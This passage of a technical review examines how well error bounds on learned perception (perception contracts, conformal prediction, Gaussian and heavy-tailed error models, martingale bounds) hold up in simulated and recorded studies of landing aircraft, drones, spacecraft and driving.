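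*Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2023) instead adds a term to the bound to allow for the fitting. Its "inverse" contract takes the estimate and returns a set that should contain the truth, which is what a controller needs during operation. A neural network trained on 5,000 samples produces this set for a quadcopter looking for its landing pad. The extra term grows with the square root of the ratio of network parameters to samples. The network has over 8,000 weights between its two hidden layers alone, so the term is likely to exceed 1, in which case the theorem guarantees nothing.

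The better evidence comes from new flights, in which the pad lay outside the predicted set 0.19% of the time. (That rate can't come from a single test of about 300 measurements, the number Sun and colleagues describe, because one miss would already be 0.33%.) When Sun and colleagues increased the delay between the camera images and the position measurements, the miss rate rose to as much as 11.05%. A contract's measured conformance applies only to the distribution that produced the samples. Hsieh and colleagues sampled states uniformly in a simulator, and they warn against reading the result as the probability that the whole system is safe.

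### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction produces a bound with a chosen coverage and makes no assumption about the shape of the error distribution. It needs n calibration cases that played no part in training, and an allowed miscoverage α, the probability that a new error exceeds the bound. Engineers give each case a score, such as the size of its error, and sort the scores from smallest to largest. The bound is the score at rank

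k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 cases and α = 5%, k is 95, so ε is the 95th smallest error.

Like the argument about the largest error, the proof relies on exchangeability. A new score is equally likely to fall into any of the n + 1 positions among the calibration scores. The probability that it is no larger than the score at rank k is therefore at least k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α.

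If k is greater than n, no calibration score is high enough and the bound is infinite. The bound is finite only if (n + 1)(1 − α) ≤ n, or equivalently α ≥ 1/(n + 1). With 99 cases, the smallest possible miscoverage is therefore 1%, and a miscoverage of one in a million requires 999,999 cases. At α = 1/(n + 1), the conformal bound is the largest error seen. Getting a finite bound that is exceeded less often from the same data requires an assumption about the tail of the error distribution, as in extreme value theory.

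### What the coverage is an average over

Suppose a team has 400 calibration cases and wants 85% coverage. The formula gives k = 341. This guarantees 85% coverage *on average*, over both new cases and calibration sets. If many teams each collected 400 cases, their bounds would hold on average in at least 85% of new cases, but some teams' bounds would hold less often than others.

A manufacturer calibrates once and then uses the same bound for years, so it cares about the coverage given its own calibration set. For a continuous score and independent cases, this coverage follows a Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. With k = 341, coverage is below 85% for about half of the teams and below 82% for about one in twenty. A team that wants to be 99% sure of at least 85% coverage has to use the 357th score instead of the 341st.

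Neither guarantee applies to coverage *in a particular situation*. Suppose the sun is low on 2% of drives. If a bound holds in only 74.5% of cases on those drives but in 99.5% of cases on the others, its overall coverage is still 99%. Engineers can calibrate separately for low sun, but only if they know in advance that it matters and have enough low-sun cases.

### From one frame to a whole run

A car makes many distance estimates on each approach, and one bad estimate may be enough to cause a collision. The upper limit on the chance of an exceedance during the whole approach is the sum of the limits for its frames, as it was for repeated brakings. A three-second approach at ten frames a second has 30 frames, so a miscoverage of 1% per frame guarantees only a limit of 30%. Lowering that limit to 1% requires a miscoverage of 1/3,000 per frame, which takes 2,999 calibration cases.

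Alternatively, engineers can treat a whole run as one case and use its largest error as the score. Then 99 runs are enough for a miscoverage of 1% per run. This also avoids counting neighbouring frames, which share the same weather and road, as separate evidence.

Some controllers can tolerate a few bad frames, and for these it is too cautious to count every exceedance as a failure. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, study an emergency braking system that brakes only in frames where it detects the obstacle. They bound the probability of detection, not an error in metres, and calculate what it implies for a whole run:

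1. They divide the distance to the obstacle into bins and count how often the module detects the obstacle in each.
2. They turn each count into a confidence interval. For 95% confidence in 40 bins at once, each interval needs a confidence of 1 − 0.05/40, or 99.875%.
3. They widen each interval, because the detection probability varies within a bin. A logistic regression fitted to all the data supplies the amount.
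4. A program called a probabilistic model checker combines the intervals with a model of the car and calculates the lowest and highest possible probability of a collision.

In the CARLA driving simulator, the car crashed in 330 of 500 runs that started at 20 m/s, 50 m from the obstacle. The 95% confidence interval for the true crash rate was 62% to 70%, and the calculated range contained this whole interval for every bin width tried. Without the widening in step 3, the range was valid only for small bins. An older method, which used raw detection rates without confidence intervals, never gave a valid range.

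The guarantee assumes that the logistic regression captures at least as much variation within each bin as exists. It also assumes that frames are independent, but the 181,000 frames used to build the model came from only 500 runs, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than the intervals suggest.

### When the controller changes its own inputs

Cleaveland and colleagues collected their detection data at a constant 6 m/s and applied them to a car that started at 20 m/s and braked. This works if detection depends only on distance. But in general, a controller's actions determine where the camera goes, and therefore which images the perception module receives. If engineers calibrate a robot's perception along its usual routes and then enlarge every detected obstacle by the resulting ε, the robot takes wider routes and views the obstacles from new angles, where the calibration may not hold.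 Recalibrating on the new routes changes ε, which changes the routes again.

Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Perceive With Confidence*, avoid this problem by making the score independent of the route. Their robot must cross a room without hitting chairs, using a pre-trained model that draws a box around each chair. They calibrated it in 400 simulated rooms, each 8 m square with one to five chairs, and ran the model from the same 2,000 sampled positions in each room. Each room gets one score, which is the smallest amount by which all the boxes must grow to enclose every visible chair from every one of those positions. The worst viewpoint determines this amount, so the score doesn't depend on which of those positions the robot visits.

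Dixit and colleagues wanted 85% coverage with 99% confidence over the draw of the calibration set. With 400 rooms, this meant using the 357th smallest score, and the boxes had to grow by 0.75 m on each side. When they instead calibrated on an average over rooms and positions, the boxes had to grow by only 0.05 m.

Enlarging the box around every chair by 0.75 m could leave the robot no free path. But in a room where the bound holds, it holds for all the sampled positions together, so a point is free if it lies outside the enlarged boxes in even one view. The robot can therefore treat only the overlap of the boxes from successive views as occupied, and this area shrinks quickly as the robot moves. A planner that never leaves the known free space then collides in at most 15% of new rooms.

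Dixit and colleagues ran both calibrations in 100 new simulated rooms, with two settings of the route planner. A misdetection means the robot at some point marked part of a chair as free space.

| Calibration | Planner setting | Misdetection | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over positions | 1 | 54% | 14% |
| Average over positions | 2 | 64% | 2% |
| Worst position in each room | 1 | 0% | 0% |
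| Worst position in each room | 2 | 2% | 0% |

The averaged calibration missed its 15% target by a wide margin, and its collision rate depended heavily on the planner. The worst-case calibration met the target with both settings but was much more conservative than necessary.

On a real four-legged robot, the worst-case method was safe in 27 of 30 trials (90%), while the averaged method collided in half of its trials. The worst-case result is consistent with the 85% guarantee but does not confirm it, because with so few trials the true rate could be from about 73% to 98%. The guarantee also did not strictly apply to these trials, because the real rooms contained four to eight chairs, more than most of the calibration rooms, and so were not drawn from the same distribution.

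The number of calibration rooms also affects the bound. Dixit and colleagues tried using some of the 400 rooms to fine-tune the perception model. With 200 rooms for tuning and 200 for calibration, the boxes had to grow by 0.64 m and the robot reached its goal in 94% of trials. With 300 for tuning and 100 for calibration, the boxes had to grow by 0.93 m and the robot reached its goal in 76% of trials. At the same 99% confidence, the bound with 100 rooms is the 94th score, which is further into the tail than the 357th of 400. Even with all 400 rooms, the highest coverage the method can certify at this confidence is about 98.9%.

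The method assumes that obstacles stand still and that the robot knows its own position. Its probability applies to rooms rather than journeys, so a robot that works in one of the 15% of rooms where the bound may fail could misdetect the same chair every day.

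## How often the bounds hold for learned perception

Setting and checking an error bound both require the true state. A simulator provides it automatically, but for real recordings researchers need a laser tracker or people to draw a box around every object. Most measurements therefore come from simulators, and the rest come from small collections of recorded flights, drives and photographs.

### Landing an aircraft and racing a drone

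Li, Yang and colleagues tested their perception contracts for landing and drone racing by counting how often the perception output lay inside the set that the contract permits. An output outside that set was an exceedance. They also ran simulated flights to see whether the vehicle stayed safe. The camera images were simulated too, but the perception software was real.

The aircraft begins its approach 2.3 km from touchdown and 120 m above the ground. A neural network finds known points on the runway in the camera image, and a geometric calculation converts them into the aircraft's position, yaw and pitch. To be safe, the aircraft must stay inside a series of boxes that shrink towards the runway. Li, Yang and colleagues varied the brightness of the ambient light and the angle of the sun.

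The algorithm narrowed the lighting conditions 12 times before it could prove the landing safe. It removed many of the dim and very bright settings, as well as some with almost normal ambient light, because glare from the sun made the runway too bright for the network to find its points. In some dimmer settings with the sun at the same angle, perception worked well because the sunlight made up for the weak ambient light. A pilot could not work out these limits from a simple rule such as "only in good light".

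Under the permitted lighting, 92.4% of about 40,000 samples satisfied the contract. That figure largely reflects the 90% target Li, Yang and colleagues had set. The algorithm had also discarded lighting in which the estimates were far from the truth, so it does not measure how well the software performs across all lighting.

They then simulated 30 approaches under permitted lighting, which produced about 30,000 estimates. Of these, 29,590 (98.6%) satisfied the contract, and all 30 approaches were safe. Eight of ten approaches under excluded lighting were unsafe. For another set of starting positions, the algorithm predicted failure for one combination of positions and lighting, and all 30 approaches simulated from that combination failed.

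In the racing study, a quadrotor flies through a series of gates in a photorealistic simulation of the researchers' laboratory. Its perception software, a particle filter, tracks many possible positions for the drone and gives more weight to those that best match the camera image. Fog and darkness varied, and the software was so sensitive to these conditions that Li, Yang and colleagues set a target of only 70%.

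| | Aircraft landing | Drone racing |
|---|---|---|
| Target conformance | 90% | 70% |
| Conformance on the fitting samples | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Conformance along simulated runs | 98.6% | 93.6% |
| Safe runs in permitted conditions | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
| Unsafe runs in excluded conditions | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

The runs are few, so 30 safe landings out of 30 show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 10%, and 20 safe races out of 20 show only that it is below about 14%. But the difference in results between permitted and excluded conditions is much too large to be chance. For these two systems, an operator can judge safety better from whether the light and fog are within the permitted range than from the conformance figure.

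### Why runs can be safe when the bound fails

During the 30 safe landings, the perception error exceeded its bound 410 times, or about 14 times per landing. Unless these errors were concentrated in a few landings, the safety proof strictly applied to almost none of the 30.

The aircraft landed safely anyway partly because the proof allows for the worst permitted estimate at every step. Real errors partly cancel out, so the aircraft usually stays well inside the computed reachable region, which is smaller than the required boxes. One of the 30 landings left the computed region, because the contract does not capture everything the perception software does, but it stayed inside the boxes.

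How long an error lasts also matters. Suppose a controller moves the aircraft sideways towards the centre line at 0.5 m/s for each metre of estimated offset. An estimate that is wrong by 2 m moves the aircraft about 10 cm if the error lasts a tenth of a second, and 1.8 m if it lasts five seconds. Under a contract that only counts exceedances, 50 isolated tenth-of-a-second errors are as bad as 50 consecutive ones, which last five seconds.

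The samples may also have been harder than the flights. The landing contract has to hold over a larger region than the aircraft visits, and views from near the intended path are probably easier. This could explain the rise from 92.4% to 98.6%. It is a weaker explanation for drone racing, where conformance rose by 21 percentage points even though Li, Yang and colleagues sampled along the planned path so that the samples and the flights would have similar distributions. The particle filter uses earlier images as well as the current one, so its accuracy may improve during a run.

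Most of the safety in these simulations seems to come from the remainder r in Powell's formula, the chance that a system is safe even though its assumptions are false. This chance could shrink quickly if errors larger than the bound came in long runs or all pushed the vehicle the same way. Glare can cause long runs of such errors because it lasts as long as the sun and the runway are in line.

### Fog, photographs and unfamiliar roads

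The contracts for landing and racing excluded bad conditions. In *Assuring Safety of Vision-Based Swarm Formation Control*, Hsieh, Koh and colleagues (2022) measured how a bound has to grow to cover errors in such conditions. Their drones work out their relative positions by comparing images of the ground, using feature matching and geometry instead of a trained model. In the AirSim simulator, the researchers placed a second drone at 10,000 random positions between 2 and 20 m from the first.

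The estimated distance scattered more widely as the true distance grew, and beyond about 15 m many estimates were far off. At that separation the two images overlap so little that the software often finds fewer than the eight matching points it needs. A fixed bound in metres would fit these errors badly. Hsieh, Koh and colleagues used a proportional bound, which allows the estimate to differ from the true value by up to a certain factor. They chose the factor to cover 99% or 90% of the samples and treated the rest as outliers, so 1% or 10% of the samples exceeded the bound by design.

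The factor grew faster than exponentially across five levels of fog. In the thickest fog, it was so large that the safety theorem no longer applied to any starting formation. The factor that covered 99% of the samples also grew more than the one that covered 90%. Fog therefore increased the largest errors more than typical ones, and a test of typical errors alone would have underestimated its effect.

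Conformal bounds also lose their guarantee when conditions change. *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (2026) calibrated bounds with computer-generated images of a spacecraft and tested them on two groups of laboratory photographs. The Lightbox photographs were taken in diffuse light, and the Sunlamp photographs under a lamp that imitates direct sunlight. An exceedance was a photograph whose true pose (position and orientation) lay outside the predicted set.

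| Specified coverage | Lightbox | Sunlamp |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80.4% | 66.0% |
| 70% | 10.4% | 1.5% |

The second row is far worse than the first because about 70% of the Lightbox photographs have errors larger than the bound for 70% coverage but smaller than the bound for 90%. If the photographs had been slightly harder, the 90% bound could have failed for most of them too.

Coverage improved when the calibration used synthetic images that another network had restyled to resemble the photographs. It reached its target at every level up to 90% but fell just short of 95%, at 94.5% on Lightbox and 93.7% on Sunlamp. The paper suggests that the network fails severely on a small fraction of photographs, with errors above every threshold tested. A moderately larger bound would not cover those errors.

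*Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification* (2026) used the same collection of images, with 1,000 synthetic images for calibration and a target of 90%. On new synthetic images, coverage ranged from 87.7% to 91.4%. On both sets of photographs, the bound on the spacecraft's orientation covered far less than 90%. Even on synthetic images, coverage varied with distance. The orientation bound covered more than 90% of cases in the middle of the distance range, but 86.0% at one end and 81.8% at the other, so it missed the target at close range, where an unexpected error is most dangerous.

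For road vehicles, *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) used conformal prediction to enlarge the boxes that a detector draws around objects, then measured the share of badly placed boxes that had grown enough to contain the whole object. The detectors had been trained on KITTI and BDD, two collections of road images. The share was noticeably lower when the detector trained on BDD processed CODA, a collection of unusual road scenes, than it was on KITTI and BDD. The paper concludes that conformal prediction cannot fully make up for a detector that has become less accurate.

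The loss of coverage is also hard to predict. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, Lee (2026) studied eight supply-chain prediction tasks that went through the same COVID-19 disruption. Coverage fell by between 0.1 and 77.1 percentage points, although standard tests for distribution shift flagged all eight tasks. The same difficulty could arise in perception tasks, which the study did not cover. Engineers may know that conditions have changed without knowing whether the bound still holds.

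### When a system underestimates its own error

Many localization programs report a standard deviation with each estimate, and engineers often use three standard deviations as the error bound. If the errors are Gaussian and the standard deviation is correct, the bound holds 99.7% of the time.

Li and Waslander (2019), in *Visual Measurement Integrity Monitoring for UAV Localization*, tested how often the position error along each axis stayed within three standard deviations. They used five real drone flights in a machine hall, where a laser tracker recorded the true position. ORB-SLAM2, a program that matches features in stereo images to a map, located the drone. With the program's default settings, the bound on one horizontal axis held in about 35%, 54%, 22%, 43% and 45% of frames on the five flights. The conditions were favourable because Li and Waslander had built the map from the true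 positions.

ORB-SLAM2 is not a learned model, but the cause of the failure could affect learned systems too. The standard deviation calculation assumes that every feature is matched to the right point, but in practice more than 10% of matches can be wrong. The default setting for pixel noise may also have been too small. Raising it made the bound hold more often, though still much less often than an alternative bound that Li and Waslander adapted from satellite navigation. The alternative also allows for one undetected wrong match. With the default settings, it held in about 95% of frames on four flights and 85% on the fifth.

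These failures do not prove that the errors were heavy-tailed, because a Gaussian error whose true standard deviation was 6.6 times the reported one would also stay within the bound in only 35% of frames. To distinguish a heavy-tailed distribution from a badly scaled one, researchers need to know how far the errors exceeded the bound, not just how often.

### Distance, occlusion and time

Perception error varies a lot between situations, and a single ε doesn't show this. Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, ran the perception software of Apollo, an open-source driving system, on real recordings from nuScenes. nuScenes is a public dataset of 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, each 20 seconds long, with the true objects marked twice a second. Piazzoni and colleagues built a perception-error model, a statistical imitation of the software's mistakes that a simulator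 can use in place of the sensors.

One study divided the surroundings into cells of 10 m by 30 degrees and sorted objects into four levels of visibility. Detection became less likely with distance and with occlusion. Straight ahead, it declined more slowly with distance for the camera than for lidar.

In their model, the probability of detection also depends on whether the software detected the same object in the previous frame. This can make a large difference to safety. Suppose a detector running at two frames a second misses a car in 10% of frames. If the misses are independent, the probability that it misses the car in six particular frames in a row, or three seconds, is one in a million. If the overall miss rate is still 10% but each miss has an 80% chance of being followed by another, the probability is 0.1 × 0.8⁵, or about 3.3%.

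Piazzoni and colleagues then simulated a pedestrian stepping into the road 500 times for each of three sensor setups. The car came within 1 m of the pedestrian in 99.2% of runs with the camera model, and in none with lidar or with all the sensors combined. The camera model detected the pedestrian about as often as the others but reported the wrong position, so a good detection rate does not remove the need for a bound on position error.

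Errors can also depend on each other. In *EMPERROR*, Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues (2025) trained a more flexible error model to imitate three camera-based detectors on nuScenes. These detectors sometimes report the same object several times at different distances along the line of sight. They also make related errors for groups of objects, such as misjudging the orientation of a whole row of parked cars. A model that disturbs each object separately cannot reproduce these patterns.

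Hanselmann and colleagues searched their model for errors that would make a route planner steer into another vehicle. For one detector, the share of scenes with a planned collision rose from 3.36% to 6.20%. The errors in these cases were no larger than those the real detector makes, so a bound on the size of each error that holds for the detector would also allow them. The planner therefore has to be safe for every combination of errors within the bound.

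### Missed and invented objects

When a detector misses an obstacle, it produces no distance estimate to compare with the true distance, and the car behaves as if the road were clear.

When a detector misses an obstacle entirely, no finite ε lets the car both drive and stay safe. Engineers could give the miss a size by treating a clear road as a reading at the sensor's maximum range, say 200 m. The braking car needs 18.75 m to stop, so missing an obstacle at that distance would be an error of 181.25 m. But a bound that large would make the car brake at every reading up to 200 m, including the reading for an empty road. A sensor with a longer range would make the error larger.

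The detector can also make the opposite error and report a distance to a phantom, an object that isn't there. The car then brakes unnecessarily and may be hit from behind by a driver who didn't expect it to stop.

Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, counted both kinds of error in real recordings from nuScenes and a second dataset, Argoverse 2. They tested three systems, and counted a miss or a phantom that lasted for many frames as one error. These are their counts for cars in the nuScenes validation set:

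| System | Sensors | Missed cars | Phantom cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB3DMOT | Lidar | 3,252 | 36,239 |
| CenterPoint | Lidar | 3,554 | 40,172 |
| BEVFusion | Lidar and camera | 3,865 | 3,440 |

BEVFusion produced less than a tenth as many phantoms as the other two but missed the most cars. Part of this difference may be because Kaul and colleagues counted detections above the same confidence score for all three systems, even though a given score does not mean the same thing in each.

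Some errors lasted more than 15 seconds. On Argoverse 2, BEVFusion failed to match a vehicle directly ahead for about 16 seconds, long enough for a car at a steady 15 m/s to travel 240 m. On nuScenes, AB3DMOT tracked a phantom object more than 20 m ahead for 19 seconds. Neither error caused an accident, because the systems were tested on recordings and were not driving the cars. In the 16-second case, both vehicles slowed down and stopped, and avoiding a collision would never have required braking harder than a moderate 2.4 m/s².

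Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below the thresholds that Kaul and colleagues chose for critical errors. The method ignores lanes, so many of the errors above the thresholds may also have been harmless. On nuScenes, about 90% of the missed cars that it rated critical for braking were outside the vehicle's path.

A certificate can still deal with missed objects if it limits something other than the size of the error. Cleaveland and colleagues used the probability of detection at each distance. A limit on how long a miss lasts would also work. If no obstacle within range went undetected for more than one second, the braking car could allow an extra 15 m, the distance it travels in that second. The 16-second miss suggests such a limit would be hard to establish for current detectors.

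### Are the errors Gaussian?

Some evidence suggests that ordinary position errors approximately follow a Gaussian distribution. Song, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *A Spatial Calibration Method for Robust Cooperative Perception*, trained PointPillars, a lidar detector, on OPV2V, a simulated driving dataset. They plotted the position errors of its bounding boxes and found similar results on both of their test sets: the errors were roughly Gaussian, and larger lengthwise than sideways.

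Whether a safety bound holds depends on the tails of the error distribution, which a histogram shows poorly. Suppose 99% of a detector's errors are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.3 m, and the other 1% are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 3 m. The histogram would look almost exactly like a single bell curve. But about 6 errors in 1,000 would exceed the braking car's 1.5 m bound, compared with about 6 in 10 million if all the errors came from the narrower Gaussian. Song and colleagues did not test the tails, and their detector's inputs contained no real sensor noise.

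Heading errors have yet another distribution. Song and colleagues note that detectors frequently mistake the front of a vehicle for its back, which produces an error close to 180 degrees. The distribution therefore has a second peak far from zero, where a Gaussian has almost no probability.

A single Gaussian poorly described the errors of the detectors studied by Hanselmann and colleagues. They scored several error models on how closely each reproduced a detector's average errors, where lower scores are better. For position errors, one fixed Gaussian scored 0.479, a Gaussian that varied with the object's position and visibility scored 0.120, and their own model scored 0.053. This supports bounds that depend on the situation, such as perception contracts. It also gives reason to expect that large errors are common in pooled data, since a mixture of narrow and wide Gaussians has more extreme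 values than one Gaussian with the same overall spread.

Hanselmann and colleagues also tried the heavy-tailed Student-t distribution. In the one comparison that used the same network and inputs, it fit position errors better than a Gaussian (0.117 against 0.138) but velocity errors worse (0.333 against 0.274). Their scores compare averages, so they give little information about the tail.

The rule for matching detections to objects can exclude the largest position errors from the statistics. Kaul and colleagues matched a detection to a true object only if their centres were within 2 m of each other. Under this rule, a car reported 5 m from its true position counts as one missed car and one false detection, and the 5 m error is left out of the position statistics. Piazzoni and colleagues allowed matches up to 10 m apart, so the same report could count as a 5 m position error. Their model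 assumed Gaussian position errors within each cell, but they did not test this assumption. No recorded position error can be larger than the matching distance, so anyone who takes ε from published errors needs to know that distance.

These measurements do not show whether perception errors are strictly heavy-tailed, but they fit better with a mixture in which most estimates have modest errors and a small share fail completely. The spacecraft photographs and the missed vehicles both suggest this pattern. A bound fitted to the modest errors could look reliable in testing and still fail badly on the complete failures.

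### How little of the evidence comes from the field

The studies of landing, racing and formation flight tested bounds from safety proofs, but in simulators. The studies with real recordings mostly tested something else, such as detection rates or a program's reported standard deviation. Small laboratory trials, such as Dixit and colleagues' 30 runs with a legged robot, fall between these two groups. None of these studies followed a vehicle in ordinary service and counted how often its certified error bound failed.

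The real recordings are also short. The 1,000 scenes in nuScenes total about 5.6 hours of driving. If a bound held throughout, engineers could conclude with 95% confidence only that errors exceed it less than about once every two hours, assuming exceedances occur independently at a constant rate.

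## What heavy-tailed errors do to a safety margin

The braking example shows how much a safety margin depends on the tail of the error distribution. Suppose the car's range error averages zero and has a standard deviation σ of 0.3 m, so the 1.5 m bound is five standard deviations. The calculation below compares a Gaussian error with a Student-t error, which has a similar bell shape but a power-law tail. The t distribution has a parameter called degrees of freedom, here 3, which makes each doubling of a large error about eight times rarer. For a t error with this standard deviation,

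P(|E| > xσ) = 1 − (2/π)[arctan x + x/(1 + x²)] ≈ 0.42/x³ for large x

| Error larger than | Gaussian | Student-t |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m (1σ) | 32% | 18% |
| 0.6 m (2σ) | 4.6% | 4.1% |
| 0.9 m (3σ) | 0.27% | 1.4% |
| 1.5 m (5σ) | 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.2 × 10⁻³ |
| 3.0 m (10σ) | 1.5 × 10⁻²³ | 4.2 × 10⁻⁴ |

Up to two standard deviations, the heavy-tailed sensor looks slightly better than the Gaussian one. But at ten frames a second, the Gaussian sensor's error exceeds the car's 1.5 m bound about 0.02 times an hour and the heavy-tailed sensor's about 117 times, more than 5,000 times as often. Half of these errors make the obstacle seem too close, which is not dangerous, and most of the others occur when the car is far from its braking point, but the certificate assumes that no error exceeds the bound.

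Real data can follow a Gaussian in the middle and depart from it in the tail. Cheng, Murray and Burdick (2021), in *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty*, fitted Gaussians to the paths of drivers on German motorways. The fit was reasonable for bounds meant to fail at least 1% of the time, but highly inaccurate for bounds meant to fail less often.

Widening the margin is practical only for the Gaussian error. To reduce the probability of an exceedance to one in a million per frame, the margin must be 4.9σ, or 1.47 m, which is less than the car already has. For the t error, it must be 75σ, or 22.5 m. That is longer than the car's stopping distance of 18.75 m, and the car would have to brake whenever its distance estimate fell to about 41 m.

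The margin remains inadequate even if the sensor's limited range rules out errors larger than 200 m. Under the t distribution, that limit excludes only about one case in a billion, so the figures above hardly change.

### How far the error goes past the bound

Errors that exceed a safety margin equally often can overshoot it by different amounts. When the Gaussian error exceeds 1.5 m, the average overshoot is 0.06 m, enough for a collision at about 0.8 m/s. When the t error exceeds 1.5 m, the average overshoot is 0.77 m, enough for a collision at about 3 m/s (11 km/h). About 22% of the t error's exceedances overshoot by more than a metre, compared with about one in seven billion for the Gaussian.

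Widening the margin makes this difference larger. Raising the bound from 1.5 m to 3 m shrinks the average overshoot to 0.03 m for Gaussian errors but increases it to 1.5 m for t-distributed errors. In a power-law tail, the average overshoot grows roughly in proportion to the bound, so a larger margin makes failures rarer but more severe on average.

Conformal prediction and other distribution-free methods control how often errors exceed a bound, but not by how much. With enough calibration data, a 99% bound is about 0.77 m for the Gaussian sensor and 1.01 m for the heavy-tailed one. Each bound fails in 1% of cases, as guaranteed, but errors that exceed it do so by an average of 0.09 m for the Gaussian sensor and 0.53 m for the heavy-tailed one.

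The expected exceedance, E[max(Y − η, 0)], accounts for both how often a loss Y exceeds a threshold η and by how much. It equals the probability of an exceedance times the average overshoot. *Toward Scalable Risk Analysis for Stochastic Systems Using Extreme Value Theory* (Arsenault, Wang and Chapman, 2022) lists it as one of the common measures of risk. At a threshold of 1.5 m, it is about 77,000 times as large for the t error as for the Gaussian.

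### When large errors come in runs

So far the errors in different frames have been independent. Suppose instead that each exceedance has a 90% chance of being followed by another in the next frame. The t sensor's 117 exceedances an hour then fall into about 12 runs, which last ten frames, or about a second, on average. The coverage per frame is the same, but the runs are fewer and longer than with independent errors.

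For the braking car this is usually a bad exchange. The car travels 1.5 m between frames. If only the frame taken 20.25 m from the obstacle overestimates the distance, then however large the error, the car brakes at the next frame, 18.75 m away, and just stops in time. If that frame and the next four all overestimate it by more than 6 m, the car starts braking at 12.75 m and hits the obstacle at 8.5 m/s. With independent t errors, the chance that five given frames all have errors this large is about 10⁻²³. If each such error has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the chance is about 1.7 × 10⁻⁵.

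Engineers often average several frames to reduce noise. Averaging ten independent Gaussian errors (after correcting for the car's own motion) cuts the standard deviation to 0.095 m, and the chance of exceeding 1.5 m falls below 10⁻⁵⁰. Averaging ten independent t-distributed errors reduces the standard deviation by the same amount, but a single 15 m error still moves the average by 1.5 m. The chance of exceeding 1.5 m therefore falls only from 3.2 × 10⁻³ to about 3.4 × 10⁻⁵. Each frame also stays in the running average for ten frames, so one bad frame makes ten consecutive averages wrong.

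Averaging does even less when frames share their errors. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance of the average of n frames is

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

With ρ = 0.5, the standard deviation of the average cannot fall below 0.21 m, however many frames the engineers average. If ten consecutive frames have the same error, their average has that error too.

A median removes isolated outliers much better. The median of 11 frames is more than 1.5 m too long only if at least six of them are, and the probability of that is less than one in a trillion if the t errors are independent. But six such frames in a row are enough to make the median wrong. It also treats a pedestrian who has just stepped into the road as an outlier for about half a second, during which the car travels 7.5 m.

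The Kalman filter has the same weakness as an average. It adjusts its estimate by a fixed share of the difference between each new measurement and the value it predicted. As Kishida notes in *Risk-Aware Control of Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2023), the filter is optimal for linear systems with Gaussian noise. The uncertainty it reports depends on the noise levels the engineers entered, not on the measurements. A 15 m outlier therefore shifts the estimate but leaves the reported uncertainty unchanged.

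### Chebyshev's inequality

Most research on safe control assumes disturbances with known bounds, according to Mestres, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions*. They point out that Kalman filters and programs that map and locate at the same time lead naturally to errors without a bound. Several kinds of guarantee replace the hard bound with another assumption, and the simplest needs only the mean and the variance. Chebyshev's inequality says that for any distribution with standard deviation σ,

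P(|E − mean| ≥ kσ) ≤ 1/k²

At 5σ, the upper limit on the probability of a larger error is 4%. This limit holds for both of the car's sensors, but it is 12 times the t sensor's actual rate and about 70,000 times the Gaussian sensor's. To guarantee that errors exceed the margin at most one time in a million, the margin has to be 1,000σ, or 300 m.

Chebyshev's inequality cannot be tightened without further assumptions. A sensor that is right in 96% of frames and wrong by exactly 1.5 m in the other 4% has a standard deviation of 0.3 m and reaches the limit. Real detectors can fail in a similar, less extreme way, usually working but occasionally failing completely, so the example is relevant to engineering practice.

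The inequality requires a bound on the variance instead of a bound on every error. An error that follows a t distribution with 2 or fewer degrees of freedom has no finite variance, so the inequality gives no limit. Even when the variance is finite, a test that contains none of the rare failures will underestimate the variance.

### Martingale bounds

Multiplying a per-frame limit by the number of frames ignores how the system behaves in between. A controller that moves away from danger after each disturbance should get credit for it. Martingale methods give that credit by following the barrier function h over a whole run. They require that, after each step, the expected value of h is at least a fixed fraction κ of its current value:

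E[h(next state) | everything so far] ≥ κh(current state)

The simplest result uses Ville's inequality. If h starts at h₀ and can never exceed B, then

P(system leaves the safe set within K steps) ≤ 1 − κ^K h₀/B

When κ = 1, the quantity B − h is never negative and its expected value never rises. Leaving the safe set means h < 0, which is the same as B − h > B. By Ville's inequality, the probability that this ever happens is at most the starting value of B − h divided by B, which is (B − h₀)/B.

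This bound holds for heavy-tailed errors because it does not depend on the size of individual drops, but it is weak. If h starts at 5 m and cannot exceed 10 m, the bound is 50%. It cannot be much lower under the same assumptions, because they allow h an even chance of moving to 10 m or to just under zero.

Cosner, Culbertson and Ames (2024), in *Bounding Stochastic Safety*, rule out such gambles by using Freedman's inequality. They assume that h never falls more than Δ below its expected value in one step, and that its variance in one step is at most v². Then

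P(system leaves the safe set within K steps) ≤ (q/(λ + q))^(λ+q) × e^λ

where λ = κ^K h₀/Δ and q = Kv²/Δ². With h₀ = 5 m, κ = 1, K = 100, v = 0.1 m and Δ = 1 m, this gives 0.3% instead of 50%. The barrier function no longer needs an upper limit, so h can simply be the distance to an obstacle.

But Δ is also a hard bound, on the change in h. If the largest possible drop in the example is 20 m instead of 1 m, the limit rises from 0.3% to 40%, even though the variance is the same. If the disturbance to the motion is Gaussian, there is generally no finite Δ. Cosner and colleagues' simulations, which include a walking robot avoiding an obstacle, all use bounded disturbances.

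*A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) removes the hard bound. It lets the drop exceed a cutoff Δ with probability at most ζ(Δ) in each step, and adds Kζ(Δ) to Freedman's limit. It also reduces q slightly when κ is below 1. Lowering the cutoff improves the Freedman term but makes drops above it more likely, so the designer can choose the cutoff that gives the smallest total.

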